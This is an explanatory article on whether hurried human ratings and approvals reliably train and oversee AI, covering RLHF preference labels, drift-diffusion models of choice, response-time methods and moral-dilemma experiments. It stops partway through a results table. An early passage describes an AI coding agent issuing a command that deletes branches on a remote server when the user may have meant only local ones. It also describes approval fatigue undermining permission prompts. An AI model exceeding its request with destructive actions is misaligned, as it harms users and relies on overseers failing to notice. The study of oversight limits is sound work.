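# Are rushed human judgments a reliable signal for training and overseeing AI?

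## What rushed judgments are and where AI depends on them

A rushed judgment is one that a person makes with too little time or attention to weigh what they consider relevant. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems train them on people's ratings of what the systems produce, and rely on people to approve, stop or correct the systems in use. People make many of these judgments in seconds, and it is an open question how closely such quick judgments match what the same people would conclude after adequate thought.

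For example, a rater sees a question to a chatbot and two answers side by side, picks one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and moves on to the next pair. Raters did this task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about their users.

A developer working with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by issuing commands itself, may instead have to decide whether to approve its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have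 meant only the branches on their own machine, and anyone approving such a command has to notice from its wording that it deletes branches on the server.

The operator of a moving machine may have almost no time to react. In March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, so she had only about a second to react largely because she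 had not been paying attention.

### How the judgments enter AI systems

The rater's choice becomes a preference label, a record of which of two outputs a person preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such labels into training. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any output a score, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form, using short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed that the chance of a rater preferring clip A to clip B depends on the gap between the two scores:

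$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's total score for a clip. When two clips have equal scores, each is predicted to be chosen half the time, and a clip that scores one point higher than the other is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap between the two clips' scores. The predicted probability that the rater picks the better clip therefore never exceeds 95%. This assumption covers only random errors. If most raters made a mistake in the same direction, fitting the model would build it into the scores as if it were a preference. The scores guide most of the agent's training, because people in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment and the reward model supplied the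 signal for the rest.

The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on the average comparison and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. Each clip lasted only one or two seconds, so they may not have needed longer to see which simulated robot moved better. Comparing text can take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about 419 seconds, or seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. Not every preference label is rushed, then, and a fixed threshold in seconds can't identify those that are, because haste depends on how much the judgment requires.

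Once a system is running, people supervise it through approvals and overrides. An approval is permission for a proposed action. An override stops, reverses or replaces what the system does or recommends. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares an approval requirement to a gate, because nothing happens without the person's contribution. It compares an override to a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can only redirect it.

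Inattention has different effects at a gate and at a switch. At a gate, the person must still act, but may start clicking out of habit. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people pass routinely provides no oversight. With a switch, an inattentive person does nothing and the machine continues. Some designs give the person limited time to veto an action, which builds a deadline into the oversight itself. A car's automatic emergency braking acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, so Baum and Laux place human control earlier, when the brake's sensitivity is set.

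Lawmakers have built on the same idea. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, among other things, to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article sets no minimum time for a decision. The time available varies widely, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) contrasts the oversight of autonomous vehicles with the less pressured oversight of AI in courts.

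### Four sources of haste

People hurry for at least four reasons, and it matters which one is at work.

A deadline limits how long a person has to make a judgment. It can come from an experimenter's timer, a veto window or an approaching obstacle. Even a fully attentive person may run out of time to look at everything relevant.

Mental load takes up people's attention without limiting their time. Psychologists produce it by having people remember a string of digits while they answer. Supervising an AI agent can produce it too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes overseers who must track a large, mixed stream of information, often more than they can keep up with, and who fall back on mental shortcuts when overloaded.

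When people make the same kind of judgment repeatedly, they have the time and ability to check but gradually stop checking. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high acceptance rate alone does not show fatigue, since most of the proposed commands may be fine.

Speed that raters choose themselves is the hardest kind to interpret. A rater with no time limit who answers in four seconds may have found the case easy, may not care, or may want to finish the batch. Her quick answers may be as good as her slow ones because she saved her time for the difficult pairs, or worse because she was indifferent, which extra time would not fix. Researchers therefore cannot use records of response times to determine how haste affected the answers. To do that, they have to randomly assign people more or less time.

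Dual-process theory also gives a reason to treat deadlines and load separately. It holds that judgments come from a quick, effortless kind of thinking and a slower, effortful kind. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a version in which "Type 1" processes run autonomously and produce a default answer, which "Type 2" thinking may or may not intervene to change. They define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information, and by its role in reasoning about hypothetical situations. Type 2 thinking is typically slow, but slowness is not part of the definition. They consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 thinking from a fast answer, and another to attribute every bias to Type 1 and every correct response to Type 2. If they are right, a digit-memory task interferes with the working memory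 that Type 2 thinking requires, while a deadline restricts only the time it usually takes, so the results of an experiment with one may not hold for the other.

The theory has many critics, and some of their criticism applies directly to rushed judgments. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys disputes the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce responses the other cannot. If intuition can produce the same answer as deliberation, cutting deliberation short will often leave the answer unchanged.

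### What counts as a considered judgment

To say that haste makes a judgment worse, one needs something to compare it with. The philosopher John Rawls offered a standard in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he wanted to pick out the moral judgments most likely to be correct and then look for principles that would account for them. A judgment qualifies as considered if it meets seven conditions:

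- Nobody will punish the judge, or otherwise make them suffer, for deciding one way rather than the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably not an especially difficult one, and of a kind likely to come up in ordinary life.
- The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
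- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- Competent judges, at other times and places, have given the same verdict on similar cases.
- The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls's last condition is that considered judgments be intuitive, by which he did not mean impulsive. An intuitive judgment may follow a thorough inquiry and a series of reflections on what each decision would lead to. The judge states which interest they would prefer, given the facts, without giving reasons. Rawls required judgments to be intuitive because he planned to test ethical principles against them, and the test would be circular if people had used those principles to reach the judgments.

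A person rating AI outputs who cannot explain her choice may therefore still have given a considered judgment, so asking for her reasons doesn't test whether she did. A rater who consciously follows a written guideline fails Rawls's last condition, but that hardly matters when nobody is using her answers to test moral theories.

None of the seven conditions sets a minimum time, either. Rawls preferred familiar cases because people have already had a chance to reflect on them, so a quick answer can draw on earlier thought. Haste mainly makes people fail the condition about facts. The developer who has not noticed that a command deletes branches on the server has not inquired into the case, even if they have firm views about deleting other people's work.

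In later work Rawls loosened the list. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and he presumed that the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. A deadline can take away the opportunity without reducing the desire, whereas repetition mostly reduces the desire. He expected people to revise even their considered judgments once they saw the principles behind them, so he did not mean the standard to be infallible.

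For ratings and approvals, it is enough to define a considered judgment loosely, as one that a person makes with adequate information, attention and calm, and would stand by. Rawls's full list of conditions is too strict for most of the available evidence because it excludes all hypothetical cases, including the invented dilemmas that psychologists often use to study moral judgment. The looser definition leaves open whether more thought improves moral judgment.

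### Reliable answers and valid ones

A judgment is reliable if the person gives the same answer when asked again, and valid, as the word is used here, if the person would stand by that answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of reliability. Ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, while random choice would have given about 50%. Choices that raters had first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers then used only the "much better" labels to test their models. With 75 comparisons, the 68.0% figure could easily be off by ten points. Some of the switching may also be harmless, because a person who finds two answers almost equally good has no firm preference to repeat.

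High reliability can be just as misleading. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will make the same choices a week later, but she may reject half of them if she is given ten free minutes with the same pairs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a subtler case. A careful rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developers wanted to know which answer was useful in some other way, such as emotional support. Her answers are stable and sincere, but they measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should determine whether labels are valid before they work on better ways of combining them. They list time pressure, which encourages snap judgments, among the things that can distort an answer.

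### Telling distortion from noise

Haste could add random error, which pushes some answers one way and some the other, or bias, which pushes them in the same direction. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose that 20% of people, given time to think, would allow an agent to delete a certain folder and 80% would refuse. If time pressure makes one person in five choose at random, the share who allow the deletion rises to 26%. Of that, 16 percentage points come from people who answer as before and 10 from those who choose at random. An experimenter might report that time pressure makes people more permissive, although their values haven't changed and the increase comes entirely from random error.

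Random answering of this kind can only move a two-way choice towards an even split. If 20% of people would allow the deletion with time to think, random answering could not explain a hurried group in which 60% allowed it, or one in which fewer than 20% did. Either result would show a bias, provided the experimenter had assigned people to hurry at random.

Even then, hurried people may have misread the command or clicked the default button, so the bias might not reflect their values. To show that haste distorts values, a study would also have to establish that people understood the case, and that the same people, given time, reverse their answer and stand by the new one. A reward model would learn the error either way, but the cause matters because a clearer display can fix a misreading but would do little if haste changed what people cared about.

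Collecting more labels helps against noise because random errors cancel out and the majority answer stays correct. It doesn't reduce bias, and it makes a wrong majority look more certain. Averaging also requires many judgments on the same question. The operator in Tempe had only one decision to make, as does a developer looking at a delete command, and in a single decision a random slip can do as much harm as a bias.

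## What models of choice predict when time is short

Haste could make people's answers noisier or shift them all in the same direction, and a model of how people choose can help predict when each will happen. The standard model in psychology and neuroscience is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence favours one option strongly enough. Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978 in a theory of memory, and researchers have since applied it to choices between foods and between a small payment now and a larger one later.

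### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B and would prefer A after enough thought. The model tracks a single number, the balance of evidence between the two answers, from when she starts weighing them until she chooses.

1. The balance starts at $x_0$. If $x_0$ is zero, she has no initial lean. If it is negative, she leans towards B before she has weighed anything.
2. The balance drifts at an average rate $v$, which stands for how much more A is worth to her than B. A strong preference means a fast drift.
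3. Noise pushes the balance up and down along the way, with a variance of 1 per unit of time.
4. She chooses A if the balance reaches $+a$ first, and B if it reaches $-a$ first.

The threshold $a$ is the amount of evidence a person requires before choosing. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a measure of how conservative the person is. People with higher thresholds decide more slowly and more consistently. Researchers usually model a deadline as a lower threshold, reasoning that waiting is already undesirable and a deadline makes it more so, which leads the person to settle for less evidence. The drift $v$ stays the same, so the model assumes that haste doesn't change what people value.

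If she has no initial lean, the chance that she picks the better option and the average time she takes are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as $av$ grows. When the two answers are worth exactly the same to her, $v$ is zero and the average time is $a^2$, the longest it can be for that threshold.

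Developers also use the formula for $P(A)$, known as the Bradley-Terry model, to train reward models. Christiano and colleagues use it to calculate the chance that a rater prefers one clip to another. The probabilities match if the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B equals $2av$. Economists call the formula the logit model, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that the drift-diffusion model reduces to this standard model of choice when one ignores response times.

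Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of threshold and preference strength. A patient rater with a mild preference ($a$ = 1.5, $v$ = 0.5) and a hurried rater with a strong one ($a$ = 0.5, $v$ = 1.5) both choose A 82% of the time, so even unlimited labels would not distinguish them.

### A worked example of noise and bias

Take a mild preference for A, with $v$ = 0.5, and compare a patient rater with a hurried one. With an initial lean, the chance of choosing A becomes

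$$P(A) = \frac{1 - e^{-2v(x_0 + a)}}{1 - e^{-4va}}$$

| Rater | Threshold $a$ | Initial lean $x_0$ | Chooses A | Mean time | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, no lean | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 1.91 | +1.5 |
| Hurried, no lean | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 0.24 | +0.5 |
| Patient, leans to B | 1.5 | −0.3 | 74% | 2.01 | +1.0 |
| Hurried, leans to B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 29% | 0.17 | −0.9 |

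If raters have no bias toward either response, hurrying only adds noise. Each hurried rater is right less often, but more labels can make up for this. If 101 such raters judge the pair independently, the majority chooses A more than 99% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels would rank the two responses correctly, but the gap it learned between their scores would be only a third of what it would learn from unhurried raters. That could matter if people hurried on some kinds of prompts but not others, because their hurried preferences would count for less in training.

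With a lean of −0.3 towards the worse answer, the patient rater still picks A 74% of the time, but the hurried rater picks it 29% of the time, so most hurried choices go to the worse answer. If 101 hurried raters share this lean, the chance that most of them choose A is below one in 100,000, and collecting more labels from such raters would make the developers more confident in the wrong answer.

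A small lean has a large effect on the hurried rater because she stops on little evidence. In this example, the balance of evidence can be translated into confidence if the rater knows that one answer is better by 0.5 but not which. The patient rater stops when she is 82% sure and the hurried one when she is 62% sure. A lean of 0.3 means starting out 57% sure of B. The hurried rater then has to go only from 57% to 62% sure of B to choose it, but from 43% to 62% sure of A to choose A. For the patient rater, the lean is small compared with the change in confidence she needs to choose either answer. The majority switches from A to B when the threshold on the balance of evidence falls below about 0.81.

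Modelling the deadline differently leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a timer interrupts the rater at a fixed moment and she picks whichever option the balance then favors. Evidence for A accumulates at an average of 0.5 per unit of time, so offsetting the lean toward B takes 0.6 units on average. If the timer goes off before then, most raters choose B.

So the model predicts that haste will bias a group's answers if its members share a lean that they would overcome with more time. They might all tend to prefer the longer answer, or all see the same pre-selected button or machine recommendation. Developers can cancel out a lean towards the answer on the left by shuffling the positions, but they can't do the same for a lean towards longer answers, because length is part of the answer itself.

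A lean towards one answer can be rational. Suppose a user has learned that 90% of an agent's commands are harmless and is content to act when 82% sure. That user is confident enough to approve every command without looking. This policy is right nine times out of ten, but it approves every harmful command, and catching those is the reason for asking a person at all. The model can represent repetition in this way, with a long run of harmless requests moving the starting point towards approval even if nobody is short of time.

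Mental load is probably better represented by a slower drift, since remembering digits may make it harder to extract evidence from the two answers. Halving $v$ to 0.25 while keeping the threshold at 1.5 lowers the patient rater's accuracy from 82% to 68% and lengthens her average time from 1.91 to 2.15. A deadline also makes her less accurate, but it makes her faster. These predictions rest on assumptions about which number each kind of haste changes, and only experiments can test them.

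Extra time can make judgments worse if the evidence is misleading. The rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant something else, has a drift towards the answer they would consider worse. With $v$ = −0.5 and no lean, she picks their preferred answer 18% of the time when patient and 38% when hurried. She needs a clearer instruction, because slowing her down would make her labels worse for the developers' purpose.

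### Why a fast answer need not be a rushed one

At a fixed threshold, people decide faster when their preferences are stronger. If the patient rater's preference for A rises from 0.5 to 2, her average time falls from 1.91 to 0.75, and she picks A 99.8% of the time instead of 82%. Someone with a preference of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9 also takes about 0.75 on average, but picks A only 71% of the time. A developer who discarded every label made in less than one unit of time would remove the hasty rater's labels along with some of the best in the dataset.

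If a rater has no lean, and her threshold and preference are fixed, the model predicts that her quickest answers to a particular pair are exactly as accurate as her slowest. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows, in the course of a proof, that the choice and the time it takes are statistically independent under these conditions. If she has a lean, her quickest answers favor the option she leans toward, because the balance needs less time to reach the nearer threshold. In the example with $x_0$ = −0.3 and a threshold of 1.5, her very quickest answers nearly all go to B, while the slowest are right about 82% of the time, as if she had started from zero.

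Quick and slow answers to the same question could therefore differ because people share a lean toward one answer, or because those who answer quickly have different preferences from those who answer slowly.

### Learning from response times

If speed reflects the strength of a preference, developers could use it as extra training data, because binary labels contain little information about strength. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The choice is the same whether a customer mildly dislikes a product or would never buy it, but the customer probably skips faster in the second case.

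Their method rests on a simple result. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With no lean, the average choice is then $\tanh(av)$, and dividing it by the average time gives

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{(a/v)\tanh(av)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Consistent, quick choices imply a strong preference, and the ratio is proportional to its strength. Li and colleagues calculated this ratio for each question, then used ordinary linear regression to estimate how much the person valued each feature of the options. In their simulations, the system had limited time with a person to find the option that person liked best, and it made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. The benefit came from questions on which people had strong preferences. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices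 and response times, then generated new answers from the fitted models, so the simulated people behaved as the method assumes.

The ratio is $v/a$, so it rises when a rater hurries and lowers the threshold $a$. It is 0.33 for the patient rater without a lean and 1.0 for the hurried one, whose preference is no stronger. The ratio therefore overstates the hurried rater's preference threefold relative to the patient rater's, whereas a reward model fitted to choices alone would understate it. Multiplying the ratio by the choice-only estimate cancels the threshold. Li and colleagues also tested an estimator of this kind, but it did less consistently well than the plain ratio.

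Response times would not have revealed the bias in the worked example either. For the hurried rater who leans towards B, the ratio is about −2.5, but her real preference and threshold imply +1. Anyone relying on this ratio would conclude that she strongly prefers the worse answer.

The ratio is also hard to use in practice because it needs averages, and most preference datasets contain only one or a few answers to each question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by training a model to predict the average time for any pair. Using the predicted times directly would carry their errors into the reward model, so they designed a training objective in which small errors largely cancel. They proved that the reward model can then be learned about as fast as if the true average times were known. Their largest test used a real dataset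 of about 500,000 AI-generated images, but an existing scoring model replaced the raters, and a drift-diffusion simulation generated the choices and times.

Echenique and colleagues address a different problem: raters disagree and usually answer anonymously. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A ($v$ = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B ($v$ = −2), all with a threshold of 1.5. About 57% of the labels favour A, but the average preference of −0.25 favours B. The choices alone do not reveal this, but response times help because the people who prefer B answer much faster. Echenique and colleagues derived a weight for each response time that makes the weighted choices average out to the true mean preference, even if each person answers only once.

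They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and ten dollars later. They compared the estimated preferences with the average of the preferences implied by each person's own choices, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction. The method scored about 0.998 using choices and response times, against 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. Response times added information, but choices alone already scored so close to 1 that there was little room to improve.

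The method assumes that the average preference is the right target, though that depends on whose intensity of preference should count. It also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If the 30% in the example preferred B only mildly but were in a hurry, they would answer just as fast, and the method would mistake their mild preference for a strong one.

### Tests on real response times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, set out to use times without trusting the exact numbers. They assume only that a person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, and only among similar comparisons. Their algorithm works as follows:

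1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, for example those by the same rater on texts of similar length.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an artificial last item with a fixed score of zero.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps reproduce the ranking, with the fastest comparison getting the largest gap and every gap above zero.

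For a group of two, with score gaps $s_1$ for the faster comparison and $s_2$ for the slower, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

Each gap is the score of the rater's chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The expression is largest when the model scores both chosen answers above the rejected ones and the gap is larger for the faster choice. For a group of one comparison, only a factor like the second remains, which is again the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore combine comparisons with and without response times.

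In simulations with artificial raters of different speeds, the method matched the ordinary one while using only 61% to 83% as much data. Its advantage was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the response times. In that case, the method raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%, but shuffling the response times lowered it to 67.2%, so the gain depended on the times being informative.

The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgments on each of 10,461 pairs. They grouped the comparisons by rater and text length, trained reward models on one randomly selected judgment per pair, and scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. As baselines, they also ranked the comparisons at random, by whether the rater called the preference "clear" or "slight", and by how much the four raters agreed.

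| What the ranking was based on | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (ordinary Bradley-Terry training) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength that the rater stated | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Ranking comparisons by response time did no better than ranking them at random, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, the time-based models beat ordinary training, at 72.4% against 70.9%, but random rankings reached 72.2%, so the times contributed almost nothing. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were unsuitable because they included the time raters spent judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and explaining their choice. If so, the result is weak evidence about datasets with a simpler task, but it shows that recording a duration is not enough to make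 it useful.

Agreement among raters did best, but hurried raters with the same bias would agree with one another, and the method would count their shared error as a strong preference.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to help a reward model adapt to a new person. They give the model a few of the person's past choices as examples, without retraining it, and have it predict the next one. They argue theoretically that the average choice follows the curved function tanh, which flattens out for strong preferences, so a model that can only apply one fixed linear rule will be wrong about some people's preferences however many examples it gets. Dividing choices by response times straightens the curve, because the result is proportional to $v$.

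The impossibility proof covers a simplified, single-layer transformer. Given enough choices by one person, ordinary logistic regression can recover their preferences from the choices alone, up to a common scale. Response times make the problem easier for this kind of transformer to solve.

Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated data from two kinds of people and tested it on a third. Adding response times raised its accuracy on the third kind from 69.4% to 87.5%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on the two it was trained on, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

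Sun and colleagues also used real data from 42 people, who each chose between pairs of foods 60 to 200 times, knowing that they would get one item at random from the pair they chose. With 16 examples from unfamiliar participants, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. So response times can help, at least when people choose between snacks they have already rated. The method also averages over several people, on the assumption that they share the same preferences, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect.

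### Reading, distraction and differing thresholds

Reading time may explain the contrast between snacks and chatbot answers. The model covers only the time a person spends weighing the options, but the recorded time also includes the time needed to take them in. In tasks with pictures, researchers often treat this extra time as a constant. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the extra time made little difference in their simulations. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

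Suppose reading two answers takes 60 seconds, and deciding between them takes one more second if the choice is clear and three if it is close. The totals are 61 and 63 seconds, so the time needed to read one extra sentence in either answer could hide the difference. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract a reading time that is the same for everyone, but they leave open the case where it varies from person to person.

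A hurried rater may also save time by reading less, which the lower-threshold model leaves out. Someone who reads only the opening paragraphs gathers evidence only about them, so the drift reflects a comparison she didn't mean to make. Likewise, if a developer overlooks the part of a command that makes it delete branches on the server, that fact can't affect the decision, and a higher threshold would help only if it led the developer to look again. The worked example may therefore understate the effect of haste on judgments of long texts and complicated commands.

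Distraction inflates response times. If a rater spends two seconds on each of nine answers and five minutes on a tenth because the phone rang, her average rises to 32 seconds and the ratio of choice to time falls to about a sixteenth of what it would have been. Ranking the times, as ResponseRank does, limits the damage because the interrupted answer only becomes the slowest in its group, but the algorithm still treats it as the weakest preference there. Li and colleagues say wandering attention limits their approach in crowdsourced work, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses. That would give up the main advantage of response times, which is that they cost almost nothing to record.

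The assumption of a common threshold matters most for rushed judgments, because the model represents haste as a low threshold. Echenique and colleagues found that when thresholds differ, their estimate of the common threshold converges on the lowest one in the group. A few very hasty raters could therefore determine how the method interprets everyone's response times. Echenique and colleagues conclude that such differences are "not harmless" and propose estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as the users of one annotation interface.

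Comparing each rater's response times only with her own solves part of the problem, but her threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before answering, may fall as she tires. Her late answers would then be fast because she had stopped checking, and a method that ranks her comparisons by speed would treat them as her strongest preferences. Grouping by session as well as by rater would help only if she kept a steady pace within each session.

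*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that the distribution of response times can reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the form of the noise in their choices. The method still requires response times to reflect how strongly the person prefers one option, and reading, interruptions and fatigue interfere with that.

Most of this remains a proposal for training chatbots. According to Echenique and colleagues, the standard preference datasets don't yet record response times. MultiPref is an exception, since it includes the time spent on each annotation. Audits have examined how long raters take, but whether those times measure preference strength is a separate question.

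### Inferring a thought process from speed

Psychologists have also used response times to argue about how people think. The drift-diffusion model explains these times more simply, with a single process that produces both fast and slow answers. Under this model, faster generous choices need not mean that generosity is intuitive and selfishness takes deliberation. If most people in a sample strongly prefer to be generous and the rest are nearly indifferent, the generous choices will be faster on average, even though everyone decides in the same way. In a sample of people who strongly prefer to keep their money, selfish choices would be faster.

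Evans and Stanovich, themselves dual-process theorists, warn against inferring intuitive thinking from a fast answer. The model supports this warning mathematically, because a short response time can result from a strong preference, a low threshold, an initial lean or a short text. These causes have different implications for whether the person would stand by the answer, and response time alone does not distinguish them.

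Randomly assigning deadlines removes part of the difficulty, because strong and weak preferences are then equally common among hurried and unhurried people. But a lower threshold alone still moves each person's choices towards 50%, even if how they think and what they want stay the same. If everyone prefers the same option, the majority choice can reverse only if there is a lean or a change in the evidence people take in. In a mixed group, a lower threshold alone can reverse it. In the earlier example, 70% of raters mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. When everyone's threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.5, those who prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, while those who prefer B still choose B 88% of the time, so the overall share for A falls from 57% to 47%.

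## Experiments on moral dilemmas under time pressure and mental load

Randomly assigning deadlines can show whether haste itself changes people's answers. Psychologists have run dozens of such experiments on moral judgment, some with deadlines and others with mental load. Most test a theory about how people make moral judgments, usually with an imaginary case in which one person must die for several others to live. The experiments can show whether haste pushes judgments in a particular direction, but not which judgment is right.

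### The switch, the footbridge and Greene's prediction

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to save them is to hit a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most people approve of hitting the switch and most refuse to push.

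Psychologists call approval of the killing a utilitarian judgment, because it favors the best overall consequences. They call refusal a deontological judgment, because it respects a right or duty whatever the consequences. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference between the two dilemmas with a dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments and controlled thought drives characteristically utilitarian ones. In his account, the idea of pushing a man to his death triggers a strong emotional response that controlled thought rarely overcomes, while hitting a switch triggers a weak response or none.

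If overruling the alarm takes effort, people who are short of time or busy with another task should refuse the sacrifice more often. The effect should be strongest in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the killer makes physical contact with the victim. Haste would then bias judgments toward refusal, as well as adding any random error.

### Early support for the theory

*Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) used mental load to test the prediction on 82 people. Each dilemma appeared on the screen letter by letter while digits scrolled beneath it. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless a parent smothers their own crying baby. About 60% of people approve of smothering the baby.

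Mental load slowed approvals of a sacrifice by about 0.75 seconds on average and did not slow refusals. It did not make approvals rarer, although the theory predicts that it should. Greene and colleagues suggested that participants were determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to approve. It also points out that the distracting task used numbers. People who approve of a sacrifice often do so because of the number of lives at stake, so a stream of digits might have led them to recheck those numbers. A task with letters or faces might not have slowed them.

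In the drift-diffusion model, load can slow answers without changing verdicts. If load halves how fast a person gathers evidence and she doubles the evidence she requires, she will make the same choices in four times the time. But if she has no initial lean, her refusals should slow as much as her approvals, so the model does not easily explain why only approvals slowed. Still, the result suggests that people under load can keep their verdicts the same by taking longer, which a deadline would prevent.

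In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas, chosen because people in a pilot study had split about evenly on them. Everyone had up to 35 seconds to read each dilemma. Half the students then had at most 8 seconds to answer, and the others had to wait three minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students answered at their own pace but were told either to respond quickly and intuitively or to deliberate for as long as they liked. The table gives the share of refusals.

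| Type of dilemma | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, death is the means of saving others | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal, death is a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the top row were statistically significant, and they are large. They fit Greene's theory, but random answering alone could also explain them, because both hurried groups split almost exactly in half. The random answering would have to be confined to those three dilemmas, though, because in the row below, haste moved the answers slightly away from an even split.

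Suter and Hertwig had another 34 students spend the three minutes on a distracting task and then answer intuitively. These students refused 31% of the time in the top-row dilemmas, the same rate as those who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig attribute this to unconscious thought during the distraction, but the students' first emotional reaction may also have faded. Either way, the students did not need to spend the three minutes consciously weighing the case.

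### Larger tests with mixed results

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. About 1,100 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four dilemmas: the switch, the footbridge, whether to divert deadly fumes from a hospital room with three patients to a room with one, and whether to throw an injured person off a sinking lifeboat. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

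| Dilemma | Approve, within 35 seconds | Approve, after 35 seconds | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 0.016 |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | < 0.001 |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 0.28 |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% | 0.06 |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% | 0.10 |

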